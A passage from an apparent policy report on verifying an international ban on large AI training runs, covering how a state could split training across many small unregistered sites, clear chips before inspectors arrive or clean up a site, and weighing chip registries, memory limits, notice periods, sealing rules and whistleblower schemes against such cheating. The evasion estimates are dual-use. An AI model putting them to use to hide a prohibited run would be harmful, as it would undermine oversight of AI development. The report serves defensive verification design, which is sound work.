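Rahman's simulator deducts 2 to 10 percent of the computing in the runs he models because copies that train alone for a while drift apart. It deducts about 1 percent for compressing the exchanges between copies. By far the largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data, because the average of several good sets of changes may not be good. This averaging leaves between 15 and 90 percent of the computing useful, depending on the number of sites and the size of the model.

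Limited memory also makes split training less efficient. A site on its own can train only a model that fits in its chips' memory, and a small model gains less and less from extra training. A developer with one large cluster would use the same computing to train a larger model. Sites can share a larger model, as pairs of sites do in the 10^26 run, but they must then compress the intermediate results they exchange, which also wastes computing.

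The losses add up quickly in that run. To achieve the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP at one site, the chips have to perform

10^26 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Because the model is too small for so much training, the result is equivalent to only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of well-planned training, about 8 percent of the computing done. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the same amount for GPT-4, released in 2023, although better algorithms would now produce a more capable model with it.

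A verifier should distinguish between the two numbers, because legal thresholds generally count operations. A dispersed run would therefore break the law some time before it produced a model as capable as the threshold implies. Rahman also thinks his adjustment for memory penalizes moderate overtraining too heavily, since developers often overtrain on purpose to get a model that is cheaper to use.

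### How far the estimate runs ahead of experiments

Covenant-72B is the largest published run of its kind that Rahman cites. It had 72.7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A standard approximation gives its size:

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The estimate for 10^24 FLOP therefore extrapolates to about twice the compute of a real run, which is a modest step. The estimate for 10^25 extrapolates to 21 times that run's compute, and the one for 10^26 to more than 200 times. The formulas for the main efficiency losses are based on even smaller experiments, with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Rahman extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies.

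Rahman says the extrapolations are mostly pessimistic, and two checks support him. His simulator originally assumed that sites could compress their exchanges 16-fold, and Covenant-72B later achieved 146-fold compression with little loss of quality. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. Extended to 625 sites, it implies that a run needs 3.5 times as much computing as at a single site, while Rahman's model implies 6.6 times.

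Other assumptions make cheating look easier than it may be. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens of fresh text, more than developers have so far gathered from the open web. Splitting models between sites is also poorly tested, and a 2,000-site run would be worth about half as much under more cautious assumptions about the resulting losses. Rahman considers it a robust finding that dispersed runs can cross the thresholds, but he is much less sure of the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

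Larger runs may exist. 0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralized computing, says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, before Covenant-72B, using technology it developed with China Mobile. Its press release does not give the total computing used. To match Covenant-72B's total, the company would have had to train the model on about 750 billion tokens. The company says it is now retraining the model in public.

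*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) fully documents a later, smaller run, which trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. This took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a nineteenth of the compute used for Covenant-72B. But 330 contributors did it in 40 days, mostly with consumer graphics cards, which a registry of AI accelerators would not cover. The run reached 63 percent of the efficiency of H100s in a data center.

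According to Epoch AI, volunteer projects have been growing about twentyfold a year, but it did not expect them to reach the frontier this decade because they could not gather enough chips. A state is less constrained, since it can buy chips or order its companies to hand them over.

### Whether dispersal is worth the trouble

By Rahman's figures, the 34-site run uses up to 544 chips and loses 63 percent of their work, so a single site would need about 200 chips to do as much in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten's results suggest that a site of that size already looks like an ordinary business in satellite images and power records.

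Dispersal would therefore hide a 10^25 run from satellites hardly better than a single building would. Its main benefit is keeping every site below the registration size. Inspectors who found 200 unregistered chips in one place would have a violation without needing to know what the chips were computing, but if they found 16, the state could say that a university had bought two servers.

The comparison changes for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would need about 30,000 chips and 30 megawatts at a single site. Satellites have a fair chance of spotting a site that size. Splitting the run removes that risk but requires about 75,000 chips at 4,706 addresses. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) describes large single data centers as attractive for governance because they are easy to detect and few companies own them. A dispersed run has neither advantage, so the verifier has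 to look for the chips and the people instead of a large data center.

### Registering memory as well as speed

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines the clusters it monitors by computing speed. It also counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are, so it already prohibits a dispersed run. The difficulty is proving that separate sites are working together.

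Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the speed limit of 16 H100-equivalents while holding more than three times the memory of 16 H100s, and so train a much larger model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes to close this gap by also requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

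In Rahman's simulations, the rule cuts the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A cheater would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50 percent more. MIRI had earlier written that the cost "nearly doubles". The burden on everyone else would be small, since a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory.

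The memory limit would not raise the cost of Rahman's cheapest runs at 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, which already fit within it. To make the two-site run harder, the treaty would need a lower size limit for registration. Halving that limit would cover any site with more than one eight-chip server, including many university departments.

### How the other countermeasures compare

Rahman rates six countermeasures on how well they would work against companies and other private groups, how well they would work against states, and how much they would burden everyone else.

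| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration by memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
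| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

He rates none of them as highly effective against a state.

Traffic monitoring is the weakest way to detect such a run. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a verifier can see only its volume and route, and a site in a 10^25 run needs less than 40 megabits per second, which is less than an average American home can upload. Limits on internet speed would work if anyone could enforce them. A limit of 10 megabits per second would raise the hardware cost of a 10^25 run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but governments would have to slow the internet across whole countries, because a hidden site could use any broadband line.

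Limiting bandwidth inside declared data centers is more practical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups, such as 128 at a time, and restricting how much data can leave each group. Answering users in text needs very little bandwidth. If every chip produced 1,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each, 128 chips would send out about 4 megabits per second. If inspectors set the limit not far above that, the group could contribute little to a dispersed training run. The method would not suit groups that generate video, and it does nothing about undeclared sites.

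Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because distributed training lets many data centers act as one. A chip registry is especially useful against a dispersed run, which wastes computing and so needs more chips. If a state declared a million H100s and secretly moved 75,000 of them to small sites for a 10^26 run, the sampling formula for declared chips gives 39 random checks a 95 percent chance of revealing the shortfall. If the state moved only the 544 chips for a 10^25 run, the same chance of detection would require about 5,500 checks.

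Location checks on the chips would help more, because inspectors could investigate any large group that stopped reporting. But current chips aren't secure enough for this, and a cheater can mix old, unregistered hardware with new in a single run. Google's experiments combined two generations of its chips without hurting the model's performance.

Financial records work best for detecting the largest purchases, since one of $1.6 million would hardly stand out anywhere. Rahman thinks private companies in market economies could not easily hide purchases of hundreds of millions of dollars. But the Super Micro case suggests that false documents can sometimes conceal even larger ones for a year or two, and a state has the added advantage of controlling its own banks.

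### Do more sites mean more to notice?

MIRI argues that a dispersed run would be hard to keep secret because technicians would have to visit every site, and the organisers could not be sure that every technician would keep quiet. With the treaty's other checks as well, such as inspections and an initial count of chips, MIRI thinks it "highly unlikely" that the operation would stay secret.

Larger runs would need more people coming and going to make repairs. While training Llama 3, Meta had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, interruptions to the 34-site run would happen once every four days, and a few trusted engineers could handle them. The 4,706-site run would have about 36 a day, though staff could fix some of them remotely.

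Using more sites also raises the risk of every other kind of exposure. Suppose each site independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being noticed by the verifier during the run, a figure chosen only for illustration. By the sampling formula, the verifier would have a 0.2 percent chance of noticing at least one site in the two-site run, 3 percent with 34 sites, 46 percent with 625 and 99 percent with 4,706. If the memory rule forced the state to use 170 sites instead of 34, the chance would rise from 3 to 16 percent. MIRI's argument is therefore strong for a run of 10^26 FLOP and weak for one of 10^24. Sites are not fully independent, though, because a leaked purchasing list could expose all of them at once.

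Iraq's nuclear program shows that involving many people does not guarantee detection. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Iraq also bought extensively for magnetic enrichment, and its buying strategy was highly successful in keeping the program secret, according to *EMIS Procurement* by Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. Despite the thousands of potential informants, inspectors learned the program's extent only after the Gulf War. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as weak against states because one country's program cannot easily reach or protect people working for another government.

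### After inspectors find one site

Random visits would be a poor way to find small sites. If a state hid 34 of them among a million plausible buildings, inspectors would have to enter about 84,000 buildings for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Challenge inspections need a lead, such as a missing chip shipment or a report from a technician.

Once inside, inspectors may find little that is illegal in itself. Rahman warns that a verifier might not be able to prove that a small site belongs to a larger run. The best evidence would be on the machines. If each site trains a full copy of the model, inspectors could find a model at one site that is far larger than 16 chips should be able to train in the time they have been running. In Agora, however, each participant holds only one part of the model, so inspectors who seized one machine would have only a fragment.

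Removing the site may not stop the run either. Agora kept training while participants joined 669 times and left 607 times. Rahman therefore recommends coordinated inspections of the suspected sites instead of inspecting them one by one. Inspectors in Iraq needed several weeks to track down the magnets, which were no longer in use by then. A verifier that finds one small training site must either act immediately, which warns the others, or trace the network while the run continues.

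## Dealing with delayed access and cleaned-up sites

In February 2003 Iran admitted that the Kalaye Electric Company had made centrifuge parts at a workshop in Tehran, but said that nobody in the country had tested centrifuges with uranium. When inspectors visited the workshop in March, officials kept them out of one building, saying it was a storeroom and they had no keys. In July Iran refused to allow swipe samples. Inspectors took them in August, five months after the March visit, and noticed that Iran had considerably altered the premises. Officials said they were turning a storeroom into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the alterations might make the samples less accurate.

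The samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. The IAEA presented the results in September, and in October Iran admitted testing centrifuges at the workshop with some of the uranium it had secretly imported in 1991. Iran had dismantled the test equipment at the end of 2002, before the inspectors' first visit. Officials also said they had scrapped the workshop's centrifuges, but according to the IAEA the machines were in storage elsewhere in Tehran. Iran blamed the particles on contaminated foreign parts, and the IAEA was still investigating that explanation in November.

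Delay worked better at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Several governments had given the IAEA information, including satellite images, that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and put up a building around it. The cylinder was allegedly designed to contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of explosives, which would have suited experiments for a nuclear bomb. After the IAEA first asked for access in February 2012, satellite images showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground over a wide area, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

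The IAEA's director general entered the building in September 2015, more than three and a half years after the request. He found signs of recent refurbishment but no chamber. Iran said it had always stored chemicals for explosives there, but samples showed no trace of them. The samples did contain two particles of processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had worked with it. The IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account, and that the work since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to check the site.

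The chamber's existence remains disputed. Kelley (2015), in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, estimates that the steel vessel would have weighed about 200 tonnes and the reinforced concrete around it about 700. Breaking them up would have taken dozens of workers and many trucks, and nobody has reported satellite images of either. Kelley suspects that Iran did the building work to find out how good the IAEA's intelligence was. But he wrote before the IAEA reported new satellite images that supported the earlier signs of a large cylinder in 2000. FDD (2017) blames weak rules on visits and sampling, which it argues the IAEA accepted because it feared derailing the 2015 nuclear deal.

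An AI site that a state had cleaned up would resemble Parchin more than Kalaye. Inspectors would have old satellite images, an altered building and an official explanation, but no particles they could use to disprove that explanation.

### What an AI operator gains from a delay

Delay gives an operator time to continue the training run. In 150 days, roughly the delay at Kalaye, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 50 times the threshold of the strictest proposed ban. In 1,300 days, roughly the delay at Parchin, they would perform 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost half the threshold of the loosest proposed ban.

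The operator can also use the delay to remove the hardware, but the chips can't train while they are being moved. An operator who packs up early loses the rest of the run, or at least the time it takes to set up again elsewhere. If the operator keeps computing until the inspectors are close, the chips will still be there for them to find.

Saving the model is much easier than saving the hardware. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on a portable drive, so a state could lose the whole site and keep the trained model. Inspectors who arrive during the run can at least stop the site from finishing it, but after it ends they can only hope to prove that it happened.

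Delay also lets the operator prepare an explanation, as Iran did when it described the changes at Kalaye as a conversion into a laboratory. Inspectors noticed those changes because they had already visited in March and May. An early visit is useful even if inspectors see only part of the site, because they can compare later visits with it.

### What disappears first

The table lists the evidence in a data center roughly in the order it can disappear. The times are rough estimates based on the size of the equipment.

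| Evidence | Time to disappear | What may remain | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running jobs | Minutes | A sudden fall in power use | A meter that reports continuously |
| Files and logs | Minutes to hours | Backups, notes and staff memories | Copies or hashes that the verifier already holds |
| Chips and servers | Hours to weeks, depending on the number | Empty racks and registry entries | Short notice and control of the exits |
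| Power cabling and cooling equipment | Weeks to months | Foundations, pipework and old satellite images | Regular satellite images |
| Power contracts and supplier records | Years, if others hold them | The records themselves | A legal duty to keep them |

Cleaning a building rarely removes every uranium particle, and even removing the building may not hide what was done there. In August 2003, after the IAEA had found an undeclared uranium compound in waste samples, Iran admitted that it had made the compound in a laboratory that no longer existed.

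A file leaves no such residue. It is a pattern of electrical or magnetic states on a drive, and writing new data in the same place replaces it. The drive weighs and works the same afterward. The chips' memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

The operator would have difficulty finding every copy of its records. Large projects produce backups, messages and notes, and engineers keep some of them on their own devices. Iran had no detailed technical reports on the Kalaye tests to show the IAEA, but the man who had run the work had kept personal notebooks. According to information the IAEA received, when Iran stopped a suspected weapons program in late 2003, staff cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces but kept full records. Iran denied that the program had existed. A state that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would also have reason to keep what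 its engineers learned.

Inspectors can look for such records only if they are allowed to search beyond the server hall. Scher suggests international search warrants covering buildings, files and computers, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. The agreement would have to stop local officials from warning the operator, who could otherwise get rid of files before the inspectors arrived.

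Hardware is slower to remove. At $30,000 each, 1,000 chips are worth $30 million, so a state would probably hide them rather than destroy them, as Iran did with the centrifuges it claimed to have scrapped. A search could still find them elsewhere. The cooling equipment and power supply are worth less but are harder to move unseen.

### Notice periods

The best-known short-notice inspection rules usually give the host between two hours and several days. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, inspectors normally have to give at least 24 hours' notice, or at least two if they are already visiting the site and want to see another building there. In exceptional cases they can give less. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, required at least 32 hours' notice before inspectors arrived in the country. Inspectors named the base only after landing,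 so the host knew they were coming but not which base they would visit.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, one state can ask for an inspection of any site in another. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before inspectors reach its airport or border crossing. It must bring them to the site's perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival. The limits are shorter for sites the state has already declared under the treaty.

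| Agreement | Minimum notice | Latest access under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, new location | 24 hours | When the notice expires |
| Additional Protocol, another building during a visit | 2 hours, or less in exceptional cases | When the notice expires |
| New START | 32 hours before arrival in the country | After the inspectors name a base and travel there |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, undeclared site | 12 hours before arrival in the country | 48 hours after notice to the perimeter, 120 hours to the interior |

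The last row assumes that inspectors arrive exactly 12 hours after the notice. In that row's 120 hours, 10,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to start and finish a run above the threshold of the strictest proposed ban while the host meets every deadline.

The delay does less harm in chemical weapons inspections because inspectors can take air, soil and waste-water samples around the perimeter while they wait. At a data center, the equivalent would be measuring heat and power from outside the fence. These measurements could show that a large load was running, but only until the operator switched it off.

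### Can 1,000 chips leave in time?

How short a notice period has to be depends on how quickly the operator could clear the building. No published measurement of this exists for AI hardware, so the example uses the following assumptions, chosen for illustration:

- The site has 1,000 H100s in 125 servers of eight chips each.
- Two workers need one hour to disconnect and pack one server.
- Ten pairs work at a time, without a break between shifts.
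- Loading the last truck and driving away takes two more hours.

The time from notice to an empty hall is then

125 servers × 1 hour ÷ 10 pairs + 2 hours = 14.5 hours

At about 130 kilograms per server, the crew would have to move some 16 tonnes, less than a fiftieth of Kelley's estimate for the chamber at Parchin. Two or three trucks could carry it. Inspectors who gave 24 hours' notice would therefore arrive too late to catch the chips, but with two hours' notice the crew would have packed only 20 of the 125 servers.

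The result depends on the packing time. If each server took half an hour to pack, the hall would be empty in just over eight hours. If each took two hours, the crew would need 27 hours, and inspectors arriving after 24 hours' notice would still find the last few servers. A verifier unsure of the packing time should plan for the shorter one.

The table shows the share of servers that the same crew could pack at larger sites.

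| Time since notice | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 16 percent | 1.6 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 24 hours | All | 19 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 48 hours | All | 38 percent | 3.8 percent |

An operator with 10,000 chips could remove them in about a day with a larger crew of 50 pairs of workers. With 100,000 chips, the same crew would need more than ten days, and the trucks would have to carry about 1,600 tonnes. Satellites would be very unlikely to miss the traffic if they passed over often enough. Kelley's argument about Parchin would then help the verifier, because images showing no such traffic would be good evidence that the chips were still there.

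Notice periods of a day or two are therefore adequate for the largest sites, doubtful for sites with 10,000 chips and nearly useless for sites with 1,000. Inspectors need to catch 1,000-chip sites only if the agreement sets a low limit, because a site that size would take decades to violate the loosest ban.

Even an inspection that arrives too late would hurt the operator. If moving and reinstalling the 1,000 chips took two weeks, the run would lose about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half of the strictest limit. The power records would also show a steady one-megawatt load that stopped within hours of the notice. The operator could blame routine maintenance once, but that explanation would be hard to believe if the load stopped after every notice.

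### Freezing the site on arrival

A verifier can stop hardware from leaving without entering the building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must start recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors enter the country. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can photograph traffic, keep their own logs and check exiting vehicles, although the host can limit what they see inside them. They may not inspect departing people or private cars.

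That exemption matters little for chemical weapons production equipment, which is bulky. It would matter more for AI, because a person can carry out a trained model on a drive in their pocket. Controlling the exits can keep hardware on the site, but not data.

The rule on vehicles also leaves a gap before the inspectors arrive. The host may have up to 24 hours after the notice before it has to record any vehicles, which is longer than it would take to empty the 1,000-chip site. Until the inspectors reach the perimeter, the host keeps the record itself. An AI agreement could close part of the gap by requiring the host to start recording when it gets the notice, and by directing satellites to the site at the same time. Photographs of departing trucks can be strong evidence, as they were with Iraq's magnets.

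Copying another provision unchanged would do more damage. It lets a host cover equipment, log off computers and switch off data displays before inspectors see them, to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. This hides very little of what inspectors need in a chemical plant, but in a data center they have come to check the computing itself, and switching it off destroys the evidence.

An AI agreement would need the opposite rule. Once notified of an inspection, the operator would have to leave every server running, or at least in place, and delete nothing. On arrival, the inspectors would seal the racks and storage drives, record the power draw and then negotiate what they could examine. The seals would protect the host's secrets during the talks, because nobody could read a sealed drive. They would also protect an honest operator from later accusations of tampering.

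Sealing can't recover what the operator deleted during the notice period. Two hours' notice is far more than an operator needs to delete a log file, and no realistic inspection could arrive much faster.

### Keeping records where the operator cannot reach them

Files can therefore serve as evidence only if a copy, or proof of what they contained, has left the operator's control before any suspicion arises. The hashes that network taps would collect at declared data centers could serve as that proof. If the operator deleted the data, the hashes would show that something was missing, and the deletion would be evidence even if the operator refused to explain it.

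Power readings are easier to protect because they are small and reveal little. A meter that reports every few minutes to a computer abroad would create a record that no one at the site could erase. The record would show when a load started, how large it was and whether it stopped when the inspectors announced their visit.

Suppliers, banks and customs offices also keep records. Wasil and colleagues describe an international bribery case that began with an American bank's report of a suspicious transaction and led authorities to seize more than $100 million. A state can order its own utility or bank to destroy records, so records held abroad are more useful. For a data center, these might include a foreign chiller maker's delivery note or a chip company's repair log. An agreement should require firms to keep such records for longer than a dispute could plausibly last. At Parchin, evidence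 about a cylinder installed in 2000 still mattered in 2015.

A site's staff can also provide evidence, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to interview them. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person, since a government can block its employees from contacting the verifier. Interviews every few months could reach an engineer before a clean-up begins and before the operator has settled on an official story.

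### Challenge inspections or continuous monitoring

The strongest argument against relying on challenge inspections is that states don't request them. According to Scher, no state has ever requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though the treaty has been in force since 1997 and gives the accused state no right to refuse. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never requested an inspection. A state that requests one must make its accusation publicly and risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

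A challenge inspection procedure may deter violations even if it has never been used, but that effect is impossible to measure. Inspectors also get no practice with an unused procedure, so the first challenge inspection of a data center would test the rules as well as the suspect's compliance.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It finds that inspectors from an international institution used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by one treaty party to another. It concludes that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup.

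The comparison is only weak evidence for that conclusion. It comes from a blog post on a two-day research event at Uppsala University, and the post doesn't give the counts behind the ratio. International institutions also tend to serve treaties with many members and many sites, where cameras save inspectors more travel. The ratio therefore describes what treaties have done and doesn't show that remote monitoring catches more cheating.

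The same data point to a problem for any agreement between the United States and China alone. Two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, so if the two governments followed the usual practice, they would choose the arrangement that has used remote monitoring least. They wouldn't have to follow it, though. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

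A similar post at the gate of a data center would make the 14.5-hour calculation irrelevant, because the inspectors would already be there. Its staff would also need few rare skills. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior AI engineers. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, whose combined pay would be up to $650,000 a year. One post at each of the 96 large data centers in Epoch AI's database would cost about $62 million a year, a sixth of the estimated price of a single 10-megawatt site. Large sites have several gates, so the total would be higher.

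Continuous monitoring covers only places the verifier already knows about, and a state hiding a site would never invite a resident inspector there. Undeclared sites therefore still require challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose letting unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. An unexplained power load might be one such trigger, though the threshold would need care because the hosts would soon lose patience with too many false alarms.

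### When the state says no

Even the best access rules fail if the state refuses to follow them. In 2010 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to give the IAEA access without delay to every site it asked to see. The IAEA asked to visit Parchin in 2012, but Iran kept it out for years, and the agency could only report that Iran had not cooperated.

An agreement can instead set the consequences of refusing access in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a small precedent, since it lets the state that requests an inspection send an observer. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* notes that the host may turn the observer away, but the final report must record the refusal. An AI agreement could apply the same principle to the inspection itself. After a fixed number of hours without access, the verifier would report a refusal to all parties as a finding in itself, without claiming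 to know what the site contained.

The finding would need to have some practical effect. For example, until the state opens the building, the verifier could presume that the site holds as many chips as its power supply could run and that all of them have been training since the last confirmed visit. A closed 10-megawatt site would then count as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and its presumed training would pass 10^24 FLOP within three days. The operator would gain nothing by waiting, because each day would add to the presumed violation, and an honest state could end the presumption by letting inspectors in.

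States will resist a rule like that, with some reason, because a military base may have a large power supply and secrets unrelated to AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles such cases by letting the host limit access as long as it makes "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern by other means. A base commander could let one inspector look into a hall from the doorway, or show that the power went to a radar. A state would find it much harder to justify refusing both access and any alternative.

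The agreement should also treat a clean-up as a violation. Only seven treaties in the Uppsala data, all of them two-party, contained clauses against concealment. With such a clause, the verifier would only have to show that the state had altered the site after the notice, which satellites can often do, and wouldn't have to prove what had been removed. At Parchin, commercial images showed the walls, the roof and the scraped ground, and the only dispute was about what had been there before.

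## Judging whether a state is hiding a training run

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a biological laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He told British intelligence that his laboratory belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made drugs and vaccines but was developing weapons from plague and other diseases. Western governments had suspected a Soviet program for years, partly because an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed this explanation. Pasechnik knew the laboratories' purpose, which satellite photographs could not show.

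An AI verifier would often be in the same position as those governments before he defected. It would have found an altered building or an unexplained power load, and the state would have given a plausible official explanation. The table shows what first exposed eight secret weapons programs. The dates are approximate because governments often had suspicions before they had good evidence.

| Program | What first exposed it | Secret work began | Exposed | Time hidden |
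|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | A defector | 1973–1974 | 1989 | 15 years |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Inspectors after the Gulf War, and a defector | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years |
| Iraqi biological weapons | Inspectors, using import records | 1985 | 1995 | 10 years |
| Iranian centrifuges (Natanz) | An opposition group | 1985 | 2002 | 17 years |
| Libyan uranium enrichment | Foreign intelligence | 1995 | 2003 | 8 years |
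| Syrian reactor | Foreign intelligence | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | Foreign intelligence | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | 2 to 3 years |
| North Korean plutonium | Inspectors' samples | 1989 | 1992 | 3 years |

Half of these programs stayed hidden for at least nine years, and all stayed hidden for at least two. A training run can finish in a few months. The verifier would have somewhat longer to detect it, because the state must first gather chips and prepare a building, but would still have to work faster than anyone did in these cases.

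Insiders probably mattered more than the table suggests. Western agencies reportedly had an informant in the smuggling network that supplied Libya, and Israel reportedly copied photographs of the Syrian reactor from an official's computer. The closest parallel to counting chips from the factory is Iraq's biological weapons program, where inspectors found that the country had imported tonnes more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted the program in July 1995 and admitted much more the next month, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan.

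The table can include only programs that came to light, and it leaves out states that disclosed their own. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. A Soviet satellite had spotted its test site in 1977, but outsiders learned how many bombs there were only when the government told them.

### How many people have to keep quiet

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three AI models: 287 for GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft's staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out suppliers' employees and the people who build and maintain the data centers.

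Suppose 500 people know about a forbidden run, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92 percent

If each person's chance is only 0.1 percent, the result is much less reassuring:

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 percent

The table extends the calculation to smaller and larger groups, and to a run that ends after 100 days.

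| People who know | 0.5 percent a year each, over one year | Over 100 days | 0.1 percent a year each, over one year | Over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 percent | 7 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent |
| 500 | 92 percent | 50 percent | 39 percent | 13 percent |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 75 percent |

Nobody has measured the chance that any one person would report secret AI work, and a tenfold error in it would change most of these conclusions. Not all of the staff will know that the run is illegal. Technicians who replace broken servers, for example, may not know this. If only 20 of the 500 know, the chance of a report within a year falls from 92 percent to about 10 percent.

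### Why informers do not act independently

The formula assumes that each employee's chance of informing is independent of the others'. In a state that punishes informers, the security service can change everyone's chances at once by watching all the staff, forbidding them to travel or threatening their families. If it catches one informer, the others become less likely to try.

Suppose the verifier does not know how good the security service is. With equal probability, it is either strict, so that each person's yearly chance of reporting is 0.01 percent, or lax, so that the chance is 0.99 percent. The average is still 0.5 percent. But 500 people would produce a report 5 percent of the time under the strict service and 99 percent of the time under the lax one, so the overall chance is

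(5 + 99) ÷ 2 = 52 percent

That is far below the 92 percent from the simple formula. Adding staff hardly raises the overall chance, because the strict service stops nearly all of them. With 1,000 people, it is still only about 55 percent.

Iraq's nuclear program shows how badly the simple formula can fail. Davis and Kay estimated that the program employed 27,000 people. If each had a 0.01 percent chance of informing in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 93 percent. Yet the main enrichment program stayed secret for most of a decade. Either each person's chance of informing was much lower, or the chances weren't independent because a shared fear kept nearly everyone quiet. Some reports may also have reached foreign governments that didn't recognise their importance.

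Baker and colleagues propose several ways to weaken a state's control over informers. Ordinary encrypted messages are not enough to protect informers, because a government can watch its engineers on video or tamper with their computers. Under their scheme, the state would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier has secured. Every visit would last equally long, so that the employer could not tell who had talked. If the state sent impostors or left people out, other employees in the group could say so. The parties would agree in advance which questions the verifier may ask, to protect legitimate secrets.

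These visits could also expose a violation that the employee does not know about, because the verifier would show each employee the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who maintains 3,000 chips might see that the declaration lists 2,000 and point out what looks like an innocent mistake. The state could not prevent this by keeping staff ignorant, though loyal and well-briefed staff could still lie.

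The verifier could also focus on rare specialists. A state that wanted to defeat the security features of AI chips would probably need experts in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them. Other countries' experts would be harder to count, especially those working for intelligence services.

Scher suggests offering informers money and guaranteeing asylum for their families as well. The payments would be modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI verifier would need its own fund, since a cheating state is unlikely to pay a fine. Rewards can attract invented stories, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when other evidence confirms the claim.

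Scher also proposes that national leaders publicly order officials to report violations, even those ordered by a superior. This could expose a ministry acting without the leader's approval. It would achieve little if the leader had approved the secret run, because the staff would know the order was for show.

Baker and colleagues mention that if AI systems replace many of the engineers, an agreement could require those systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove that behaviour, but the person who did so could become an informer.

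### Putting the evidence together

A report from an insider, like a satellite image, can be wrong. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It needs three numbers:

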